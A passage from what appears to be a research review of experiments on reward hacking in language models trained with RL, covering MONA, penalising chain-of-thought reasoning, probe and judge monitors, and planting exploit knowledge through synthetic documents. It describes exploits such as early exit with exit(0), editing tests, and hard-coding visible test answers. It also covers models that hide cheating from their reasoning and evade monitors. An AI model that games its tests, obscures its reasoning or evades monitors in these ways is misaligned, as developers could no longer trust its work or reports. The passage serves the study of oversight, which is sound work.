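The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision. This fits the theory in the previous section, because RL can't strengthen a behaviour that hardly ever appears in the model's attempts, however large the reward. The slanted summaries did appear, so training strengthened those. A penalty on the text therefore cannot explain why the summaries left out nationality. A habit from before RL can apparently have the same effect as such a penalty.

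*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) describes a similar experiment without a monitor. A 7-billion-parameter chat model learned through RL to base loan decisions entirely on a single attribute, such as nationality or gender, for example by approving every Canadian applicant. It seldom gave that attribute as a reason.

The starting model's inclinations also determined whether there was any cheating for MONA to prevent. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model had so little tendency to cheat that ordinary RL and MONA both produced honest agents. The researchers also built an auction task in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried several ways of colluding, some of them ingenious, but always drifted back to competitive bidding. The researchers attribute this to the training setup and treat the task as inconclusive.

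In the final version of the test-writing task, the prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because it had already trained so much on similar problems that it would otherwise have had no room to improve through RL. Ordinary RL led to cheating even without this prompt, but the researchers think the prompt affected what the agents tried, since earlier finetuning had shaped that part of the model's behaviour less.

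MONA gives a model no incentive to start writing weak tests, but it might not give a model that already writes them after pretraining an incentive to stop. Filan pressed Lindner on this, arguing that if the rater considers only whether tests are correct, ten copies of one trivial test deserve full marks and are also the easiest tests to write. Lindner replied that the model wouldn't be inclined to write them at first, and that MONA wouldn't push it in that direction. He also thought that the rater probably preferred more comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason MONA worked here. The researchers never ran the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness.

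This seems to me the weakest point in the case for using MONA against imported exploits. Under a KL penalty, options with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, as the previous section explained. If a model started out writing weak tests half the time, and the overseer couldn't tell them from good ones, it would go on writing them about half the time. Training reduces the habit only if the overseer rates the honest option at least slightly higher. Lindner expects this will usually happen, because the first steps of an exploit tend to look strange to someone who doesn't know their purpose. That is plausible for blocking a camera, but less so for weak tests, which look much like what a hurried programmer would write.

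The gridworld experiment is the only direct test of unlearning. Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it learned to push in one box instead, in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs, and the other two looked similar. Since this agent already cheated every time, MONA can't have worked just by keeping it from discovering the exploit, so most of the effect must have come from the change in incentives.

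This was a favourable case, however. Moving a box towards the camera wastes moves for an agent doing the intended task, so the approval reward discouraged cheating. The agent was also a small network that had learned only how to act on this grid. A language model may have learned an exploit from thousands of texts, along with a general sense of when people get away with it. Nobody in these experiments planted such an exploit in a language model and then tried to remove it with MONA.

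### Exploits that fit inside one step

The test-writing task also contained a one-step exploit, a kind that MONA doesn't address. At the coding step, the agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that the agent sometimes did this, and did it more often under ordinary RL, for reasons he couldn't explain. The researchers suppressed the exploit by penalising long programs, because listing special cases makes a program longer. A length penalty wouldn't prevent a call to exit(0), which is shorter than almost any genuine solution.

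MONA, like ordinary RL, still rewarded the coding step for passing tests. An agent working on someone else's repository with existing tests could therefore exit early and collect the reward immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step exploits are still the easier problem, because a single step gives an agent fewer ways to deceive its overseer and less opportunity to reach situations people don't understand. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. Lindner suggested that an overseer might judge an agent's approach after an hour of work, whereas ordinary RL might let the agent work for a day and then grade the result. He considers the usual way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of single responses, already close to MONA, with one response as the step.

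Larger steps allow more exploits, though. If a step lasted an hour, a coding agent could weaken the tests, write code that passes them and tidy up afterwards, all within that step.

Reasoning models pose a similar difficulty. If RL rewards only the final answer, odd text in the chain of thought can help prepare an exploit. Lindner thought that rewarding thoughts for looking good might then lead the model to obfuscate its reasoning. He hoped researchers would study this in the training that developers actually use for reasoning models. In the MONA experiments, the test-writing prompts told the model to give no reasoning, so the overseer graded only its work there.

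### Where the approval comes from

MONA's benefits depend on approval that reflects how good a step seems rather than what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a variant of the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the summary. Cheating returned, even though MONA still trained each step separately. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would base its decisions on nationality.

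The paper describes several ways to produce approval, which become less safe as they depend more on results. The most cautious overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task, which rules out anything the overseer couldn't carry out personally. An overseer can also judge how useful the step will be to the agent without seeing what the agent does next, and the main language-model experiments simulated this kind of judgement. In the least safe version, the overseer plays out the whole task and returns the score as approval, which amounts to ordinary RL.

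A prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the agent will eventually do, falls somewhere in between. Traders might notice that a loan summary conveys nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

More generally, Filan argued that an overseer who doesn't foresee an exploit won't reward preparing for it, and one who fully understands it will reject it. But an overseer might reward the preparation if they can tell that a step will lead to good results but not that it will do so in a bad way. Lindner agreed, though he thought such overseers would be uncommon. They may be less rare in coding, where an experienced reviewer can often tell that a change will make the tests pass without having checked that it does so legitimately.

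People can't judge every step, so developers would probably train a model to give the approval. Heath made a first attempt at this in the gridworld. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

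### What the method costs

MONA agents will almost by definition earn less measured reward, because ordinary RL optimises total reward and MONA doesn't. Whether they are less useful depends on how far developers can trust the measure. In both language-model tasks, the MONA agents scored lower on the training reward but did better by the standard the designers cared about.

An agent trained with MONA can also outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect after taking over from the agent, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. At every step the agent chooses the best action by the expert's own estimates, which the expert may not do. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, where he often recognises a student's idea as excellent although he would never have come up with it.

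An agent trained this way would still miss strategies that are good for reasons no overseer can see. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled leading players, who recognised it as brilliant only afterwards, and the researchers think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted the example because Lee thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it, and because people can understand many surprising computer moves by looking about ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner liked the idea but didn't expect Google DeepMind to fund it.

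There is also no general rule for how performance changes as an agent looks further ahead. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in turn, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91 points. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends with −91. The researchers use a similar problem to explain why they can offer no guarantee, even with perfect training. A step that looks good in the short run may lead to something much better or much worse later, possibly including an exploit.

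Collecting approval is also expensive, although Lindner said that approval sometimes made training more efficient by helping agents find good first steps. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised developers to rely on monitoring and fixing faulty rewards as long as people could detect the exploits, except when even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all. Lindner said the team had originally hoped to try MONA on more realistic tasks, such as improving a coding agent that someone would want to use, but at the time they could not get ordinary multi-step RL to work well enough on language models to make the comparison.

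## Experiments that penalise reasoning about cheating

MONA's overseer judged what agents did, while the other practice is to grade the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. Most work on this practice starts from a paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which contains two studies. In one, a monitor read a model's reasoning during training but did not affect its reward. In the other, which used a less advanced model, the monitor's verdict became part of the reward.

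### Reading the reasoning without penalising it

During the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, the early-exit and skipped-test exploits spread to nearly every coding task once they began to earn reward. Both leave recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could later find the cases with a simple search and compare them with those the GPT-4o monitor had flagged.

Reading the reasoning as well as the actions raised the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it flagged, from 60% to 95%. Most of that gain came from the early exit, where recall rose from 40% to 93%. For skipped tests, it rose from 80% to 97%. The share of false alarms increased only slightly. About 77% of the monitor's flags matched one of the two exploits, against 81% without the reasoning, and some of the unmatched flags were probably other kinds of cheating.

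The monitor also flagged exploits that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected answers out of a test file. GPT-4o was a weaker programmer than the agent, so a monitor apparently doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors. But the recall figures cover two exploits that people already knew to look for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have used others that neither they nor the monitor detected.

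The developers fixed the bugs that allowed both exploits, and the cheating quickly dropped. They did not penalise the model for its thoughts during the run. However, fixing only the bugs that a monitor flags could gradually favour exploits that the monitor misses.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

In the other study, the researchers deliberately left a loophole that let the agent edit the tests and the testing framework, although they had prompted it not to. They identified cheating by restoring the original tests, as described earlier. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the chain of thought.

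Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. By about halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating because the agent had come to state its plans more plainly, not because the monitor had improved.

The researchers then trained an agent that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. Throughout training, this agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical attempt, the agent considered a few sensible approaches to the bug in its reasoning, then changed a test so that it would pass. As in the worked example from the theory section, there was less cheating, but almost none of what remained was visible in the reasoning.

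Whether that is an improvement depends on what developers can see besides the monitor's output. The penalised agent behaved better, but someone relying only on the monitor would have concluded that it had stopped cheating, while the same monitor would have caught the unpenalised agent almost every time. Baker and colleagues give this loss of oversight more weight than the better behaviour. They advise developers to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept somewhat worse performance or higher costs, which they call a monitorability tax. They leave open whether developers could safely supervise only part of the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, also lists direct supervision among the ways that reasoning could become unreadable, and calls for research on the tradeoff.

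### Throwing away flagged attempts instead

Developers can also use a monitor after training, by having the agent retry a task until an attempt passes. Suppose an agent cheats openly in 70 of 100 attempts, cheats without mentioning it in 2, and works honestly in 28. If the monitor catches every open cheat, discarding those attempts leaves 2 cheats among 30, or about 7%. Training against the same monitor starts from the same mixture, but it also rewards the 2 unmentioned cheats, which makes them more common.

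Baker and colleagues compared training an agent against the monitor with using the monitor to filter an ordinary agent's attempts, allowing up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly than the ordinary agent with its flagged attempts removed, and cheated at the same low rate. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among accepted attempts began to rise quickly for the agent trained against the monitor, but stayed low for the ordinary agent.

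Discarding attempts also had a drawback. By the middle of training, the ordinary agent cheated so consistently, and said so, that it often failed to produce a single acceptable attempt in 32 tries. That failure is serious, but developers can see from it that something is wrong with the agent. The agent trained against the monitor could always produce an attempt that the monitor accepted.

### How far the result carries

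This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that supervising reasoning can't stop a model from using exploits it already knows.

Baker and colleagues say that exploits this simple could get past the monitor only because it never saw the agent's edits. They hid the agent's actions to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and a developer would have no reason to hide them. The exploit also took little thought. The researchers expect elaborate exploits to be much harder for a model to carry out without writing about them, but they expect this protection to weaken as models get better at working without written reasoning.

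Nobody established where the agent learned the exploit. Any model trained on a lot of code has probably encountered the idea of changing a test to make it pass, and the prompt also introduced the idea by telling the agent not to edit the tests. We would expect cheating to start low and rise whether the agent knew the exploit beforehand or found it during RL. To distinguish between the two, the researchers would have needed a second agent that didn't know the exploit beforehand.

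Other groups have since seen the same pattern in models that anyone can download. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced it in two settings, one where honest work could earn the reward and one where only cheating could. In both, probes (simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations) could still detect cheating after the text monitor had failed. The probes were not used to compute the reward.

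*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an exploit that a model already knows before RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved short Python problems and could see two of the three unit tests for each. It could earn the full reward with code that worked only for the two visible tests. Before RL, the researchers briefly finetuned the model on examples of this cheating so that it would try both honest and dishonest solutions. During RL, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read the prompt and the reasoning and gave a higher reward when it judged that the model was not cheating.

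The model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it went back to cheating, and the monitor stopped detecting it. So in this case, penalising reasoning about cheating did not permanently remove an exploit the model already had before RL. However, finetuning on examples of cheating differs from pretraining because it gives a model the habit of cheating as well as the knowledge of how to do it. The monitor was also no more capable than the model it monitored.

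Anwar and colleagues ran two more tests. In one, the model answered hard mathematics questions. The grader accepted any negative number as correct, and hints in the prompt encouraged the model to try one. In the other, a related model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earned its reward if the result compiled, even if it said nothing of substance. In both tests, cheating grew more slowly with the penalty but still grew, and the monitor became less accurate. The penalty doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, because accuracy also fell, though by less, when the researchers rewarded only results. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a related effect from grading outputs alone.

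The penalised reasoning stayed legible, averaging between 3.95 and 4.00 when another model graded its legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. The same model's scores for how fully the reasoning accounted for the answer rose with the penalty in two of the three tests, from 0.81 to 1.67 on the Python problems and from 2.13 to 3.27 on the mathematics. A reader who judged the reasoning by how clear and complete it looked could easily have thought that the penalty had helped.

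### The same reading from very different runs

In the experiments so far, the monitor's readings improved while cheating continued. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, asked whether a low reading is any indication of how much a model cheats. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. The model usually cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. They did not teach the model this exploit beforehand or check whether the model already knew it.

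Their main monitor measured how early in its reasoning the model settles on an answer, on the theory that a model with a shortcut settles sooner. It cut the reasoning off at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model answer four times from each. If c is the share of those answers that match the model's final one, the score is the weighted average

ψ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅

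with weights that add up to one. A model that has its answer from the start scores 1, and a model that settles only at the very end scores 0. A cheaper version used a single cut, a quarter of the way through. In both versions, training compared eight attempts at the same problem and penalised those that scored above the group's average.

Each version had three training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. The table shows the last 128 attempts from each run, along with one run that had no monitor.

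| Penalty | Median score | Passed only the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Five cuts, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in all six penalised runs, but the share of attempts that passed only the visible test ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were also a poor guide to cheating, since among the single-cut runs, the one that cheated most had the lowest average. In the runs that cheated heavily, the model had learned to settle on its answer later while still using the exploit.

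Zhou and Tao point out that their design made a zero penalty easy to reach. The penalty was relative, so eight attempts incurred no penalty if they all settled equally early or equally late. The important result is that the penalty was zero both in runs where most passing programs were sound and in runs where almost none were, and only the hidden tests revealed the difference.

A third monitor, a probe, failed because it was applied at a different position in training than in testing. It had done best in a preliminary check on recorded attempts, where it had about a 78% chance of ranking a random cheating attempt as more suspicious than a random honest one. But that check used the model's activations at the end of the code, while training used those after an extra question and answer. At that later position, the probe's score was practically zero from the first step, whatever the model did.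 A developer who looked only at the score would have seen no sign of cheating, even though all three runs with this probe ended with about 95–97% of attempts cheating.

The study had only three runs for each monitor, too few to show how often a penalty of this kind works. The model still cheated in the three better runs, and the results might have become worse with more training. The KL penalty was also very weak, and earlier work had found that cheating and evasion were both common in that setting.

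### Penalties that reduced cheating

Some penalties did most of what their designers wanted. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a classifier that read the model's internal states as it wrote code. The reward was

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they don't, ψ is the classifier's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

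Without the penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheats, compared with 1–5% when λ was 2 or 10. The model also passed honestly more often, with honest passes rising from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. A separate model judged the finished programs to produce these figures, and hidden tests supported them. Honest solutions that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–19%. In a shorter set of runs with the larger Qwen3-14B, cheating fell from 96% of passes to 4%.

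Weaker penalties did much less. With λ at 1, about 30% of passes were still cheats, and with λ at 0.5, 81% were, about the same as with no penalty. The formula helps explain why. If λ is 0.5, a cheat that the classifier is certain about still earns 0.5 points, while an honest attempt that fails earns at most zero. If λ is 1, the cheat earns zero too. Most honest attempts at hard problems fail, so a penalty has to make detected cheating earn less than honest failure.

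The model already knew the exploit in this study, because the prompt told it that printing the expected outputs for the example inputs counted as success. Without such prompts, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. Training can therefore suppress an exploit that a model already knows, at least when the knowledge comes from a prompt. But the classifier responded to the model's internal states, so the result doesn't show that grading written reasoning would have worked.

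Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared monitor designs more systematically in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten runs for each condition. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In the medical one, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it could pad short biographies with invented facts. The researchers did not prompt or finetune the model to cheat. They trained it without chain of thought, so the monitors judged its answers or activations. The results are therefore evidence about penalties in general rather than about grading reasoning.

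In the coding environment, simple penalties failed in most runs, whether the monitor was a probe or Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model used as a judge. The judge could read the code that replaced the tests. Letting a monitor see the work, which Baker and colleagues had not done, therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch evasion, at least with judges of this quality. A second judge would not have been a reliable check either. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

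To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, the researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Simulated monitors with 90% or even 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A model can learn to exploit mistakes that a monitor makes consistently, but not random ones.

An accurate monitor can make cheating earn less than honest attempts. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a cheat earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating typically began to rise sharply, so they earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. By the same arithmetic, cheating earns more once the monitor's accuracy drops below about 82%. A real monitor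 might start above that level and fall below it as the model changes.

The same calculation suggests that easier problems should reduce cheating, since honest attempts earn more reward on average when they succeed more often. Wong and colleagues tested this by mixing in easier problems, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. In the runs where cheating still appeared, it began about 70 steps later on average.

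Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. Light penalties had no effect, and the model cheated without trying to evade the monitor. With the heaviest penalties, which rose in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. More capable judges remained more effective during training, even though all the judges had performed about equally well beforehand.

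The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems and a stronger judge. In the medical environment, agreement with wrong guesses fell by 22–23 percentage points, to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge lowered the rate of cheating by 86 points, eliminating the problem, while the improved probe lowered it by only 9. The easier problems made the probe's results slightly worse. The researchers still do not consider monitoring a substitute for repairing the environment. They leave for future work the question of whether behaviours learned in pretraining respond differently from new ones.

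### Early and late in training

In both the OpenAI experiment and the Python test by Anwar and colleagues, cheating was low at first and increased later, even though the penalty on reasoning never changed. This fits the earlier theory that the penalty removes open cheating but training still rewards any cheating the monitor doesn't flag.

A short trial can therefore be misleading. In Zhou and Tao's study, all nine runs with a monitor looked much alike until about step 27 of 120. Three prefix-penalised runs ended in heavy cheating, which began at steps 40, 54 and 96. In the run without a monitor, it began at step 54, later than in one of the penalised runs.

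Longer training does not always increase cheating. Jiang and colleagues continued some of their runs well past the original 120 steps. With one probe and a penalty strength (λ) of 1, the share of passes that were cheats fell from about 30% to 0.0%, measured between steps 260 and 360. With a different probe at the same strength, it was still about 51%. With λ at 10, cheating stayed close to zero with both probes. But when the researchers used a classifier based on the words in the program, the model's wording changed until, by step 240, the classifier ranked cheats as less suspicious than honest work, and cheating returned to 46% of passes in training. A classifier based on the final code's structure and literal values still held cheating to about 1% at step 240.

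These runs suggest that a penalty keeps working if the monitor's score continues to track cheating as the model changes. Written reasoning seems a poor basis for that score when the model can cheat without it, because the model can easily change the text and still cheat. If an exploit leaves an unmistakable trace in the code, it is harder for the model to remove the evidence and still use the exploit.

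Baker and colleagues note that if developers had a reliable measure of cheating for every task, they could benefit from the penalty early in training and stop before the reasoning becomes misleading. The experiment measured cheating by restoring the original tests. If developers had such a measure for real work, they could put it directly into the reward and would have much less need to grade the reasoning.

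## Experiments that plant knowledge of the exploit before training

In the experiments so far, researchers rarely knew whether a model had encountered an exploit before RL began. They can remove that doubt by planting the knowledge themselves, through documents or a prompt, before running RL. None of the experiments below trains a model against a monitor that penalises reasoning about cheating, but several include a KL penalty, which also puts some pressure on the written reasoning.

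### The design

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this design in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about exploits in coding tests either by finetuning it on synthetic documents, with no mention of the exploits in the RL prompts, or by describing the exploits in the system prompt before every task. They then used RL to train the model on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Anthropic's production environments had contained the same loopholes.

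The Anthropic researchers mainly wanted to know what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Their cheating models also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in tests unrelated to the training tasks. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. Researchers could also use the same design to test whether RL turns planted knowledge into cheating, and whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

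A prompt that describes the exploit shows it to the model at every attempt, so the model has nothing to recall. A model trained on documents about the exploit has to recall it and connect it with the task, as it would with something from pretraining. But planted documents are far more concentrated than the same material in a normal corpus. Golechha and colleagues trained only on these documents at this stage, making two passes through their roughly 70,000 documents, for a total of about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried mixing their documents with ordinary text, in one case so that only 1% of the documents described reward hacking.

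### Learning to cheat from documents alone

Golechha's team at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with openly available models: Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. After training the models on the documents, the team gave them a short round of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The team then used RL to train them on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. A model earned 1 point for properly formatted reasoning and 4 more for passing the tests. The team ran each model twice in the document version, without a KL penalty.

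Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, although the prompts never mentioned an exploit. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat. The Olmo models almost never used the exploits after the document training, so the team had to compare more attempts per problem and loosen a limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability.

The GPT-OSS models did not fail for lack of knowledge. When a prompt described the exploits, the GPT-OSS models trained on the documents tried them more often than the original versions did. The team also ran RL on document-trained models, because of a configuration mistake, with prompts that described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in those runs. This fits the theory that RL can strengthen only what appears in a model's own attempts. But the Olmo models started from checkpoints with no post-training,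 while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effects of other differences between the two families.

GPT-OSS models do not seem especially resistant to cheating in general. In earlier work, EleutherAI finetuned models on worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20b cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. In other RL experiments, on a more varied set of coding tasks, GPT-OSS-120b found exploits fairly easily without any planted knowledge of them. Training on examples of an exploit in use may make a model more likely to use it than training on documents that describe it.

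Golechha and colleagues do not report what the Olmo models would have done without the documents, but *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* includes that comparison for other models. Its researchers, at Meta and Duke University, trained four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on about 49,000 documents that described the same three exploits and called them misaligned. They also removed any conversation that mentioned the exploits from the instruction tuning that followed. All four models still learned to cheat during RL. In this setting, cheating needed both the knowledge and the reward. Two of the models rarely passed the tests, honestly or by cheating, when they were given the same RL without the documents, and two other versions that had the documents but no RL also rarely passed.

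*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast after planting examples instead of descriptions. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could rewrite both the file that stated the puzzle and the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when put straight into RL. The researchers then finetuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Because they had kept every solution that passed the check, about 1.2% were cheats. In the RL that followed, two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80–90%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

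The planted examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the model used. The finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check to accept anything, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. The models differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but it is one of the few between a planted exploit and one found during RL in the same environment.

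### How often the reasoning admits the exploit

Golechha and colleagues searched the reasoning for words connected with the exploits. In the runs that combined documents with prompts, mentions of exploits roughly tracked their use in Olmo-7B and both GPT-OSS models, but Olmo-32B used exploits without mentioning them. This measure is crude because it also counts a model that mentions an exploit in order to reject it. The team later found that the GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning and described the exploit in only one of them. They do not state whether the combined runs included a KL penalty.

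The Meta and Duke researchers used a more careful method. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning behind each confirmed cheat and decide whether it acknowledged the exploit, left it out, or presented it as legitimate. A person independently labelled 150 cases and agreed with Claude on 93% of them. The table gives the percentage of cheats in which the reasoning acknowledged the exploit. In the first five columns, the prompt described the exploits and there was no KL penalty. In the last column, the model knew of the exploits only from documents, and the KL penalty had a β of 0.01.

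| Model | Asked to cheat | Told only to pass the tests | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Told that only misaligned AIs cheat | Documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 0.0 |

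Llama and Gemma almost never mentioned the exploit when they had learned about it from planted documents. When a prompt described the exploits instead, Gemma acknowledged at least 88% of its cheats, even if the prompt also forbade using them. A monitor that read Gemma's reasoning would therefore have caught nearly all the cheats in the prompted runs but almost none in the document runs. The documents may not fully explain this difference, because the document runs also had a KL penalty and started from models with different instruction tuning.

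The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. They acknowledged about 70% of their cheats in the document runs, but under 2% when the prompt prohibited cheating. They still cheated despite the prohibition, which affected their reasoning much as a penalty would have. A model told not to cheat probably rarely writes that it is about to cheat, so from the start, RL reinforces more unstated cheats than stated ones.

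These results weaken the hope that exploits known from pretraining will at least be visible in a model's reasoning until training penalises that reasoning. For two of the four models, planted knowledge led to cheating that did not show in their reasoning, even before any monitor was part of the reward.

### How a KL penalty reaches the reasoning

Golechha's team suspected that the KL penalty was one reason models tried to solve a problem properly in their reasoning but then submitted an exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a follow-up by the same three researchers in June 2026.

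The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log(π/π₀) in the KL term splits into a sum with one term for each token. Subtracting β times this sum from the score has the same effect, on average, as giving each token a small reward of its own:

reward for a token = β · log(π₀(token) / π(token))

Here π₀(token) and π(token) are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give to the token, given the text before it. A token doesn't change the score if both models give it the same probability. Suppose that, at some point in the reasoning, the starting model gives "exit" a probability of 0.001 and the trained model gives it 0.9. If β is 0.02, writing "exit" there lowers the score by 0.02 × log(900), or about 0.14 points.

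This is a small penalty compared with the 4 points for passing the tests. But if the exploit works just as well without the sentence that announces it, the model gets the 4 points either way, and the penalty makes training favour the version without the sentence. UK AISI connect this with a prediction by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind that reasoning becomes misleading when the text that earns the most reward cannot also describe how the model reached its answer. A KL penalty can create this conflict even if the developers did not choose to reward or penalise reasoning.

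To test the KL penalty's effect, UK AISI described the three exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. Honest attempts solved fewer than 2% of the problems. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the output, for example by checking whether an attempt that cheated had also discussed cheating. Over three random seeds, Olmo-32B learned to cheat with or without the penalty, but its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which UK AISI trained with only one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss, the quantity that training minimises, in these experiments.

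The researchers then tried two countermeasures. When they applied the KL penalty to the final code but not to the reasoning, unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half. When they kept the full penalty but also subtracted 0.5 points for a mismatch between reasoning and output, nearly all the reasoning became faithful.

The second countermeasure made the cheating visible but did not stop it, since a model that admitted its exploit still earned the 4 points. A monitor could flag those attempts, but this is useful only if developers don't penalise the model for what the monitor finds. The same judge set the penalty and measured its success, so some of the improvement might just be text that satisfies the judge. UK AISI acknowledge that training for faithfulness could backfire in this way.

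All the KL comparisons used exploits described in the prompt. In their March summary, Golechha and colleagues say the effect also appeared with planted documents, but their document-only runs had no KL penalty, and the comparisons they describe used prompts. The Meta and Duke document runs all had the same nonzero penalty. So the effect of a KL penalty on reasoning about an exploit known only from documents has not yet been measured.

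A KL penalty also differs from deliberate step-level supervision. It slightly penalizes plans to cheat, original ideas about the bug, and the exploit's code, whereas a reasoning monitor can heavily penalize plans to cheat alone. The experiments suggest that very slight pressure can change the reasoning when the exploit doesn't depend on that reasoning. They don't show how much cheating a strong and accurate monitor would have prevented.

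### Habit, internal reasoning or suppressed text

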